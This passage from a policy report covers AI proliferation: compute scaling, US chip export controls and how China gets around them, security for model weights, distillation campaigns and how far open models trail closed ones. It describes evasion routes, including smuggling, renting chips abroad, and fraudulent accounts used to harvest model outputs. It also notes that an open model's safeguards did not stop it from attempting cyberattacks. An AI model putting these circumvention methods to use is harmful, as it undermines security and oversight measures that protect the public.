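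If the leaders stay ahead, they can use their lead for defence. A company with the best model for finding software flaws can use it to find and fix them before weaker models reach the public. Pilz and colleagues add that a large developer can run many more copies of its model than an attacker can, which could help even when the models are about equally good.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the lead of better-funded developers will shrink because each extra dollar of compute improves a model less than the last. In the simulation that MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026) summarises, one developer's budget grows 3.6-fold a year and another's never grows. The gap in their models' prediction errors widens for a while and then closes, because better chips and algorithms bring even the fixed budget to the point where more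 compute hardly helps.

The simulation covers models that learn to predict text from a fixed body of data. According to the same brief, the result might not hold in contests between opponents, or for models that train on synthetic data and learn skills beyond imitating people.

The same three researchers and two colleagues later qualified the argument themselves. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show that the answer depends on how you measure ability. Let $P(C)$ be a model's performance when its developer uses effective compute $C$. Suppose two developers start from $C_0$, and their compute grows by factors of $a$ and $b$ a year, with $b$ the larger. Fogelson and colleagues call a measure "meek" if

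$$\lim_{t \to \infty}\left[P(b^t C_0) - P(a^t C_0)\right] = 0$$

for every such pair, so that the poorer developer always catches up in the end, and "mighty" if the gap persists.

Any measure with a ceiling is meek. If $P$ is the percentage of questions a model gets right on a fixed test, both developers approach a limit of at most 100%. If $P$ is instead the logarithm of compute, which some research suggests is close to the right scale for general ability, the gap is $t \log(b/a)$, which grows forever. When one developer's budget grows 3.6-fold a year and the other's stays constant, the richer developer's lead in compute grows by more than half an order of magnitude every year. Under mild conditions, an unbounded measure is meek only if it grows more slowly than $\log\log C$, and few things people care about are likely to grow that slowly.

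Their example is two software engineers who use AI. One gives the model tasks of a fixed length and wants fewer mistakes. This engineer eventually finds little difference between a cheap model and an expensive one. The other wants the model to handle ever longer tasks, and always prefers the expensive one. Attackers differ in the same way. A group that needs correct answers to a fixed list of technical questions will eventually do as well with a cheap model as with an expensive one. A group trying to break into a bank that defends itself with the newest AI needs a model that can compete with the bank's.

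### When an older model is good enough

The leaders' advantage protects people only where a better model can counter what a worse one does, which is partly true of cyberattacks. If defenders use the best models to find and repair flaws, attackers with a model three years out of date will find less to exploit in the repaired systems. The old model will still work against systems that nobody repairs, such as old equipment in a hospital or a water plant, so it may be good enough for serious harm if defenders are slow.

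Biology looks worse. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. A defender with the better model still has to test, manufacture and distribute a treatment, all of which are slower than computation. Because better AI doesn't make people's bodies harder to infect, a model that can help a group make a pandemic pathogen remains capable of doing so until physical defences of the kind Toner wants are in place.

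Some evidence suggests that parts of that task have a ceiling and that models are already near it. Zhang describes a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting that OpenAI ran before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 2025. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the leading models came within five points of the company's estimate for human experts. A lead in compute gives little advantage on a test like this, though a written test is much easier than laboratory work.

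Reliability is another reason for caution about old models. A plan with 20 steps succeeds 36% of the time if each step works 95% of the time, and 82% if each works 99% of the time. Under the scaling law that Fogelson and colleagues use, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. If progress triples what a fixed budget can buy each year, that increase takes about four years. Small differences between models on a test can therefore matter a lot in a long project, unless the attacker can check each step and try again, as someone writing attack software often can.

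Training is the slowest route for a small group as long as anyone publishes models less than a year behind the frontier, but it limits how long controls on the other routes could work. Even if every developer stopped publishing weights today, nobody stole any, and every provider turned away every attacker, a group with $1 million could train the equivalent of a current $500 million model in 2032 if training costs fall threefold a year, or in 2028 if they fall sixtyfold. Defences against whatever that model can do would have to be in place by then.

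## Chip controls against rival states

A state that wants to match the best AI models has to train its own now, because the best models will have improved by the time training gets cheaper. Training at that level takes tens of thousands of advanced chips. Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep those chips from China, the one rival with enough money and engineers to use them on the scale American companies do.

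### Why chips are the input to control

Very few companies can make an advanced AI chip or the things it depends on. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and one Taiwanese foundry, TSMC, makes most of the chips in American data centres, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. TSMC's lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon, come from ASML in the Netherlands. The American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of the most advanced machines to China since 2019, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

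AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor working. The United States banned its sale to China in December 2024, and Chinese factories can't make enough. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, could put Chinese-made memory into only about 16% of its 2026 AI chips.

Kemp thought nearly any state could build a basic centrifuge alone, but no state makes advanced AI chips without relying on others. Even the United States depends on the Taiwanese factory and the Dutch machines.

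American law covers these foreign companies through the "foreign direct product" rule, which applies to items made entirely abroad if the maker used American technology, software or equipment. TSMC therefore needs American permission to send an advanced chip from Taiwan to Shanghai. In 2024 the US government extended the rule to chipmaking machines that contain even one American-origin chip. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* estimates that this covers virtually every such machine in the world.

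### Licence, shipment and end use

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issued the first rules in October 2022. They covered advanced chips and chipmaking machines but still allowed products like the H800, a chip with slower connections that DeepSeek used. In October 2023 BIS began judging chips by performance density, roughly the computing power per unit of chip area, instead of connection speed. It also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop China from buying through middlemen, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. The December 2024 rules added memory and more machinery, with the stated aim of limiting China's ability to make advanced chips itself (Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*).

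A seller whose chip exceeds the limits has to apply to BIS for a licence, which BIS can refuse, grant or grant with conditions. Once the chip ships, the control holds only if the declared buyer is the real one, and after delivery it depends on whom the owner lets use the chip. Until November 2026 the rules mostly did not cover use after delivery, so a Chinese company could rent time on a chip abroad that nobody could legally have sold to it.

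### Ways past the control

A buyer can avoid needing a licence by choosing a product that falls just under the limits. According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards normally used for gaming and design in 2026, and used them for AI.

Smugglers evade controls at the shipment stage. In one case they replaced the Nvidia labels on top chips with those of an invented brand. That network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips, or about 6,400 at an assumed $25,000 each. This is a small number for a country, but known cases are a poor guide to the total. Trade data are a better sign of the scale. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began to require permits for chip exports, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%. Some of that trade may have moved to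 other routes, but a drop that large suggests that pressure on one transit country can have a large effect.

Buying chips before a ban takes effect can soften it for years, because finished chips keep working. But a stockpile of memory shrinks with each new chip made. Huawei fills most of its memory shortage with stockpiles, smuggled parts or slower substitutes, and the stockpiles will run out.

China also makes its own chips, but not yet enough good ones to do without these workarounds. 80,000 Hours estimates that American production of AI computing power is about 50 times China's, and expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute at the end of 2027.

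Renting has been the largest channel. Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle to use top chips, and ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, though most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to train a model and fly home with it.

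On 16 November 2026 BIS restricted the renting of computing power. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre, in any country, that gives a company based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count together towards the limit. Chips already installed abroad can also fall under the rule if their owner starts renting them to such a company, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers.

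The limit blocks frontier training but still allows substantial training runs below that level. With 750 chips, a company gets 18,000 chip-hours a day, so training Grok 4 would take 37 years and training DeepSeek-V3 would take about five months. A company could also rent 700 chips at each of several sites and claim that the sites are unconnected. Pooling those chips for one run would break the rule, but someone would have to detect it before the rule could be enforced.

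The same rule now also requires a foundry to get a licence before handing over advanced chips designed by a company that BIS hasn't approved or authorised, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight. This makes it harder for a Chinese designer to have its chips made abroad under another company's name.

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If that is about right, renting gave Chinese companies access to a very large amount of computing power. Nvidia expects no overall loss because other customers are waiting for the same chips. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, so the rules' full effect won't be visible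 before 2027.

### The H200 licences

In December 2025, while Washington was tightening other rules, President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, an Nvidia chip now two generations behind the company's best. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials worried that blanket bans were pushing Chinese companies to develop their own chips, and thought selling them an older American chip might slow that effort.

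Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions attached to the licences. Nvidia could send China no more than half the quantity it shipped to American customers. Each chip had to pass through the United States for independent testing and a 25% tariff, and buyers had to accept screening procedures.

By May 2026 the US government had cleared ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but none had received any because the Chinese government had advised them to hold back. It wanted to support China's own chipmakers, and reportedly feared that chips routed through American territory might contain hidden vulnerabilities (Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*). Nvidia later made some deliveries, and reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China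 in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped these shipments.

Nvidia did not disclose how many H200s it sold. At $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 96,000 chips. Reuters reported that several major Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000, so the total would be about 100,000 if all ten approved companies had received that many. Both rough estimates are far below the 600,000 H200s that Reuters found waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

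### Shares of compute and the gap between models

The United States holds about 75% of the world's frontier AI compute and China about 15%, according to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter that cites Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11%, measured by electrical power. By either measure, China is second in the world, far behind the United States. The American lead is larger among the companies that train the best models. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad (ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*).

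Chinese models are much closer than that ratio suggests. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and checks how long after an American model a Chinese one reaches the same score. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, runs its own tests. It treats models like students sitting an exam, where a model of ability $\theta_i$ solves a task of difficulty $\delta_j$ with probability

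$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

and it estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. With this method CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested a model that came out in June. DeepSeek made its own estimate for V4, which the Council on Foreign Relations quotes.

| Estimate by | What it covers | Months behind the American frontier |
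|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026, overall | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026, cyber tasks | About 4 |
| DeepSeek | Its own V4 | 3 to 6 |

Stanford's *AI Index* concluded instead that the gap had "effectively closed", because the top American model led by only 2.7% in March 2026, as Business Today (2026) reported. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the gap at about 3%.

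A small percentage gap and an eight-month lag can both be true, because the size of a gap in scores depends on the test. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% on graduate-level science questions and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, the scores were 44% and 78%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and strong models all score near the maximum on easy ones. CAISI's ratings across all its tests imply that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task where DeepSeek V4 succeeds half the time. CAISI is part of a government that wants to be ahead, but it committed to its tests before it saw the results, while DeepSeek chose its own tests.

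The gap in months may still understate the American lead. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but ChinaTalk notes that American companies often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out, and suggests adding about two months. But Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models have trailed by only four months on average since January 2026, so the gap was probably near the narrow end of its range in the first half of the year. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, thinks it may now widen to as much as nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, among other pressures.

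### What the controls have bought

The Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold advantage in compute should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the ratio is worth about 3.25 months. If $R$ is the ratio of American to Chinese compute, the expected lead in months is

$$L = 3.25\,\log_2 R$$

The actual lead is about half of that, mainly because of distillation and partly because research methods leak out.

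This formula gives a rough idea of what controls can achieve. If the United States somehow cut off China's access to all American chips, about two-thirds of its supply, the ratio would rise from 16 to 48 and the expected lead would grow by about five months. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would add about a quarter to a Chinese stock of some 2.6 million H100-equivalents (15% of Stanford HAI's world total), shortening the lead by about one month. Both calculations assume the whole country's compute goes to the leading laboratories, so they are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

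Defenders of the controls can argue that a few months are worth having. Anthropic argues that America and its allies already have the advantage and mainly need to avoid wasting it. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from tighter controls, but Nvidia, which has argued that the controls only shut it out of the Chinese market, has at least as much at stake on the other side. The independent evidence mostly favours the defenders. Huawei can't get enough memory, server imports fell when Malaysia began to require permits, and Chinese companies go abroad to rent the chips that Nvidia may not sell them, none of which would have happened if the controls had no effect.

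Critics reply that China closed most of the gap while the controls were in force. According to DW, China went from up to five years behind to a few months behind, and companies that lacked the best chips turned to open models built on "good enough" technology. The controls may also have sped up China's development of its own chips. Beijing's treatment of the H200 supports this, because it kept out 600,000 of them to protect its own chipmakers, even though doing so set it back by about a month.

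Chinese companies might have narrowed the gap further with more chips, so their progress doesn't prove that controls failed. If Chinese laboratories would have had four times as much compute without controls, then by the formula the controls account for 6.5 of the 13 months. Nobody knows the true multiple. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they could not have matched American spending even in a free market.

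The argument that controls push China toward self-sufficiency is harder to answer. China was likely to want its own chips anyway, but a ban gives Chinese companies a reason to buy Huawei's even when they are worse. If Chinese production catches up in the 2030s, the controls will have given the United States a larger lead for several years, but it will no longer be able to use chip supply as leverage over China. American output is 50 times China's, so that point looks distant. The United States tried to delay it by selling H200s to China, but this failed because China didn't want to depend on them.

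Chip controls have delayed China but have not kept any AI capability from it for long. Since 2023, Chinese developers have matched each American advance within 4 to 14 months. A rival that lags behind can still be dangerous. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, on a simulated attack against a small corporate network. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, but it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

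Chip controls limit how much a rival can use a model more than they limit how good the model is. A state with a fifth of the compute may have a model almost as capable, but it can run only about a fifth as many copies for research, surveillance or hacking. The number of copies matters more as companies hand over more of their research to AI systems. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks American companies may already be widening the gap in this way. If so, a lead in chips could turn into a growing lead in models, and the figure of 3.25 months per doubling would be too low.

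### Smaller states

Smaller states are much easier to keep from frontier AI than China is. Russia, Iran and North Korea are on the same embargo list as China, and none of them has a chip industry like Huawei's. Khan's drawings and suppliers were enough to get Pakistan started on centrifuges, but the drawings of an Nvidia chip would be useless to a country without a factory like TSMC's. Washington also has more leverage over smaller states. Malaysia gave way when threatened with restrictions, while Beijing responded to the November rules by promising countermeasures.

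Before November, the United States already required licences for advanced chips sent to about 40 countries, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). It then added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it thinks chips sent there are likely to end up elsewhere. Many of these governments are not rivals, and a friendly state can usually get chips by accepting American terms. The United Arab Emirates, for instance, can still receive them through companies that Washington has approved in advance.

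A hostile smaller state could eventually buy chips from China instead. This is a minor worry as long as Huawei can't meet demand in China, but it would become serious if Chinese output grew quickly. Such a state also doesn't need a frontier model to do harm. It could train a model of DeepSeek-V3's size in five months on 750 rented chips, or download a better one for free.

### Someone who never meant to train

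Chip controls barely affect a terrorist group or lone actor who only wants to use a model. The largest open models run on about 13 H100s, far below the November rule's threshold of about 750. The rule also covers only companies that are based in an embargoed country or Macau, or owned from one of those places. A criminal group that rents ten chips through a shell company in Europe is outside the rule on both counts. To cover someone running one copy of a large model, BIS would have to lower the threshold nearly sixtyfold, and it would then have to check a vast number of ordinary businesses.

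The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 restricted exports of the weights of some advanced models, which are closer to what a non-state group would want than chips are. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

Chip controls affect non-state actors indirectly, because most Chinese AI companies release their best models for anyone to download. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out. If a shortage of chips holds Z.ai or DeepSeek back by three months, everyone who relies on their downloadable models, including criminals, waits three months longer. But if DW is right that the same shortage pushed Chinese companies towards open models in the first place, the controls have also helped make more models available to non-state actors.

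## Stolen and imitated models

An actor that can't get the chips for a frontier training run can try to steal another developer's model weights, or query that developer's model and train its own on the answers. Either method costs far less than training from scratch. Both still require skills, staff or hardware that lone actors and most terrorist groups lack, so they mainly benefit states, companies and the most capable criminals.

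### Attackers and the security that stops them

Developers and their critics mostly discuss theft in terms that the American research organisation RAND proposed. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five categories by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and describes five matching levels of security. A system at level 3, for example, can probably stop attackers in category 3 and below. The estimates draw on interviews with 32 experts from government, security companies and AI developers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same categories.

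| Category | Resources for one operation, at most | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2. Opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million, or an employee with access | Top criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled staff |
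| 4. Leading cyber institutions, standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, state infrastructure | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| 5. The most capable states, top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | A handful of operations worldwide |

RAND puts well-resourced terrorist organisations in category 3, but few groups would qualify. Al-Qaeda's known weapons budget of a few thousand dollars fits category 2. To qualify for category 3, a group with $1 million would still need ten experienced security professionals and the infrastructure for a major cyberattack. A state-sponsored group may belong in category 4, and so may a smaller state that could never train a frontier model. RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on hacking, which would pay for 40 to 80 operations at $10 million each.

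Each security level adds to the one before. Level 2 is mostly ordinary good practice applied everywhere, and it does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level. Level 3 reduces the number of people who can reach the weights, requires them to use software that makes the weights harder to copy, and adds a programme to catch disloyal employees. Khan, who stole drawings he had access to at Urenco, was an insider of this kind. At level 4 the developer builds the most important protections into hardware instead of relying on ordinary software. At level 5 it keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except for the copies that serve customers.

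RAND also wants two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. An attacker with a chance $p$ of getting through each layer has a chance $p^n$ of getting through $n$ layers. To use invented probabilities, an attacker who gets through each layer half the time gets through two layers 25% of the time and eight layers 0.4% of the time. One who gets through each layer 90% of the time gets through two layers 81% of the time and eight 43% of the time. This is why a system that is very good against criminals can be poor against a state. Real layers are also less independent than the formula assumes, because a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine bypasses all of them.

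Model weights are large, so limiting how fast data can leave the system makes them slower to steal. Level 4 includes hardware that sets such a limit. Copying out one terabyte would take about twelve days at one megabyte per second and about three years at ten kilobytes per second. But a commercial model also has to send out its answers, and a million people reading at once would need tens of megabytes per second. RAND's experts argued heatedly about the limit. Some thought it extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it would fail to stop thieves and would badly hamper legitimate use.

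The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than strong ones. Their opinions on levels 4 and 5 ranged from believing that level 3 security would stop anyone to believing that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. So the claim that a developer can keep out most criminals has better support than any claim about keeping out a major power.

### The level developers have reached

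*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside assessment from 2026, puts frontier AI companies broadly at RAND's security level 3. That may be too high. Level 3 requires suppliers to be as secure as the developer itself, but the assessment describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used access given to a contractor to reach the company's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. Nobody has reported that the group also copied the model's weights.

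Developers' plans for higher security levels were limited in 2025. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a critique that predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety policy, found that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its weights against states, and judged that Anthropic was not on track to do so in time. Google DeepMind's plan went no higher than level 4, which it applied only to AI that could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost. OpenAI planned to write a security standard later.

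RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5, that the necessary measures might take five years to develop, and that a company would probably need help from national security agencies. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a standard for level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026, but no data centre meets it yet.

A developer at level 3 will therefore probably keep its model from a criminal gang, but has no good reason to expect to keep it from a major power that makes stealing it a priority. Level 4 would help less than it seems to. RAND defines it as stopping most standard state operations, but the most capable states can each run more than a hundred of those a year. If level 4 stopped 90% of them, a state that made ten independent attempts on one developer would still have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

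The same arithmetic applies to criminals, since there are many gangs and several developers. Bunn observed that thieves look for the weakest nuclear site. If four companies reach security level 3 and a fifth keeps a nearly equal model at level 2, criminals will go to the fifth, so the industry's average level is a poor measure of this risk.

Models have already leaked without any elaborate operation. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites Meta's language model, which appeared online in 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. A leak doesn't require a break-in, which may be why Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft at the end of 2025. The public record probably misses some thefts too. Many of the national security experts RAND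 interviewed said the vast majority of major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Thieves can also take research methods instead of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that methods are harder to guard, because they exist in code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can reveal one in a short conversation. If better methods triple efficiency each year, a thief who obtained a year's worth of secret ones would need about a third of the compute for the same result. That saving is very valuable to a state or company that trains models but nearly worthless to a terrorist group, for which a $500 million training run would still cost about $170 million.

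### Imitating a model through its answers

In distillation, one model, called the student, learns from the answers of another, called the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's model is disputed, and it usually breaks the competitor's terms of service.

In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically harvesting its models' answers, according to Just Security. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). By September, Anthropic had reported further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*.

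The US government then made the same accusation in an advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies alleged that these companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

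China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day. A spokesperson called its claims groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted on the claims, according to Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times. Chinese officials had been a little more accommodating in private talks in July, when they said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

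The charge of a double standard has some merit. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that American developers arguably trained their own models on pirated books and scraped articles. It also cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used a Moonshot model, among others, to generate early training data. This matters to whether distillation is fair, but not to whether it helps Chinese companies catch up.

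The accusations come from competitors of the accused companies or from those competitors' government, and Moonshot has denied building its models this way. The most recent allegation, that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, rests largely on anonymous sources, and nobody has published server logs or training data to support it, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. There is better evidence that the practice is widespread. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found descriptions of companies and universities using American models' answers to train domestic ones, with Beijing's encouragement, according to its report in The Straits Times. The documents don't establish how many of these companies and universities used fake accounts.

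### What distillation can and cannot copy

Distillation transfers selected skills from a teacher model to a student model, but not the teacher's weights. A skill transfers only as far as the imitator asks the teacher about it and the student can learn it. The Straits Times reports that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

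The imitator still needs its own training run because, by a rough calculation, the harvested text is much smaller than a full training set. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 1,000 words each, they would total about 0.1 terabytes. RAND mentions a rumour that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its 2023 model, on more than 10 terabytes, so the harvested text would be about 1% of that. The agencies could still be right to call distillation the core of the strategy, because a small amount of worked reasoning from a better model may teach a student far more than the same amount of ordinary text. That would also explain why, according to the American companies, the harvesters sought the models' hidden reasoning as well as their final answers.

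Distillation also can't copy a model the developer hasn't released. Anthropic said the campaigns against it targeted its generally available models. Someone who steals the weights can get the best internal model months before any customer sees it, so a state that wants to match the leading developers has a reason to steal even if it can distil released models freely.

Developers can make distillation harder. Anthropic said early evidence suggested that its new safeguards had cut the harvested data by 90% to 99%, and that it often banned accounts within two hours of a campaign's start. According to sources in the IBTimes UK article, the Chinese laboratories responded by turning to OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser. If so, Anthropic's safeguards mostly moved the distillation to another company, and the protection of all developers depends on the least careful one. Tom's Hardware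 reports that foreign buyers also purchase records of other people's conversations through legitimate accounts, which no provider can easily prevent.

The Institute for Progress estimates that ending distillation completely would add at most about six months to the American lead over China, about as much as cutting off China's entire supply of American chips.

A terrorist or lone actor has little use for distillation. If the provider's model would answer a dangerous question, the attacker can ask it directly, and if it refuses, there is no answer to train a copy on. Copying is useful to companies and states that want to sell the result, run it at large scale or stop depending on the provider. The danger to everyone else arises if the imitator then publishes its model.

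### After a state steals a model

A state that has stolen a frontier model has good reasons to keep it to itself. The model gives the state an advantage only over countries that don't have it. Criminals and terrorists with a copy could attack the thief as easily as the victim. Showing off the model might also reveal the theft, and the victim could then find the hole in its security or retaliate. The thief's best course is often to use the copy secretly for research, intelligence and hacking.

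But the more a state uses the stolen model, the more people and machines have to handle it. The state would gain little by keeping the weights on one isolated network, and much more by giving them to its army, laboratories and national AI companies. Those companies might build products on the model, and one that normally publishes its models might publish a model derived from it. The government would probably try to stop that, since the victim might recognise its own model.

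Governments also lose secrets that they try hard to keep. RAND lists breaches at several American intelligence agencies, including the theft of the CIA's hacking tools, which ended up with WikiLeaks. In 2017, a leaked NSA tool helped spread the WannaCry ransomware, which RAND says hit 200,000 computers in 150 countries. Software companies could repair the flaw that the tool exploited, but nobody could issue a repair for a leaked model.

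It is also hard to ensure that a thief no longer has a stolen model. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop stolen weights from spreading further while only a limited group has them, but that it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made more copies. No one can yet prove that they have deleted a model, so a state that admitted the theft and promised to destroy its copy could not convince the victim that it had done so.

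Theft by a criminal group is worse for everyone else than theft by a state, because a gang has no national advantage to protect. It might sell the weights to several buyers, or demand a ransom and post them online if the developer refused to pay. Level 3 security leaves the most capable thieves able to steal a model, but it protects against those most likely to spread it. It is therefore a better barrier against terrorists than its weakness against states suggests.

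The risk added by a state's stolen copy depends on how long the model stays ahead of what the public can download. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance per year of letting its weights leak to the public, and a state that stole them has a 5% chance per year. The theft raises the chance of a public leak from 2% to about 7% in the first year, and from about 10% to about 30% over five years. The five-year figures matter only if nobody publishes a comparable model in the meantime, and open-weight models have recently trailed the frontier by less than a year.

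## Published model weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives everyone the result of its training run, so terrorists, criminals and smaller states no longer have to pay for one themselves. They all gain access on the same day, in every country, whereas a state that steals a model has reasons to keep its copy to itself.

Keeping a dangerous capability from non-state actors therefore depends on the least cautious developer able to build it. Suppose ten companies could build such a model, and each is independently 90% likely to keep it closed. The chance that all ten do so is only 35%. Once one of them publishes, the other nine can no longer keep that capability from anyone. Commey describes a similar case from January 2025, when DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 and American companies could no longer restrict access to capable reasoning models by keeping their own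 closed.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Most new capabilities now reach open-weight models about half a year after they first appear in a closed model. According to Commey, UK AISI found in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In the institute's tests between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. Ahmed reports two more estimates from that autumn, by Mozilla and Epoch AI.

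| Estimate by | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, 2025 | Open and closed models on cyber tasks | 6 to 10 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open and closed models overall | 4 on average |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open models and the frontier | 3 to 6 |
| Epoch AI, autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 |

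These estimates measure different things, so the table doesn't show that the lag shrank and then grew. The evidence for UK AISI's trend is also limited, because the institute published no breakdown by model for 2025 and its longer tests covered only a few simulated networks.

Measuring how many months open models lag behind closed ones can hide tasks that the open models can't do at all. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a test in which models tried to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model, scored 32%, ahead of the previous best open model at 24%. But it never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, which the best closed models achieved on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

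The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, which an ordinary customer can't do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal would therefore see a smaller difference between K3 and a closed model with its safeguards on than these scores suggest, and might do better with K3 for some tasks.

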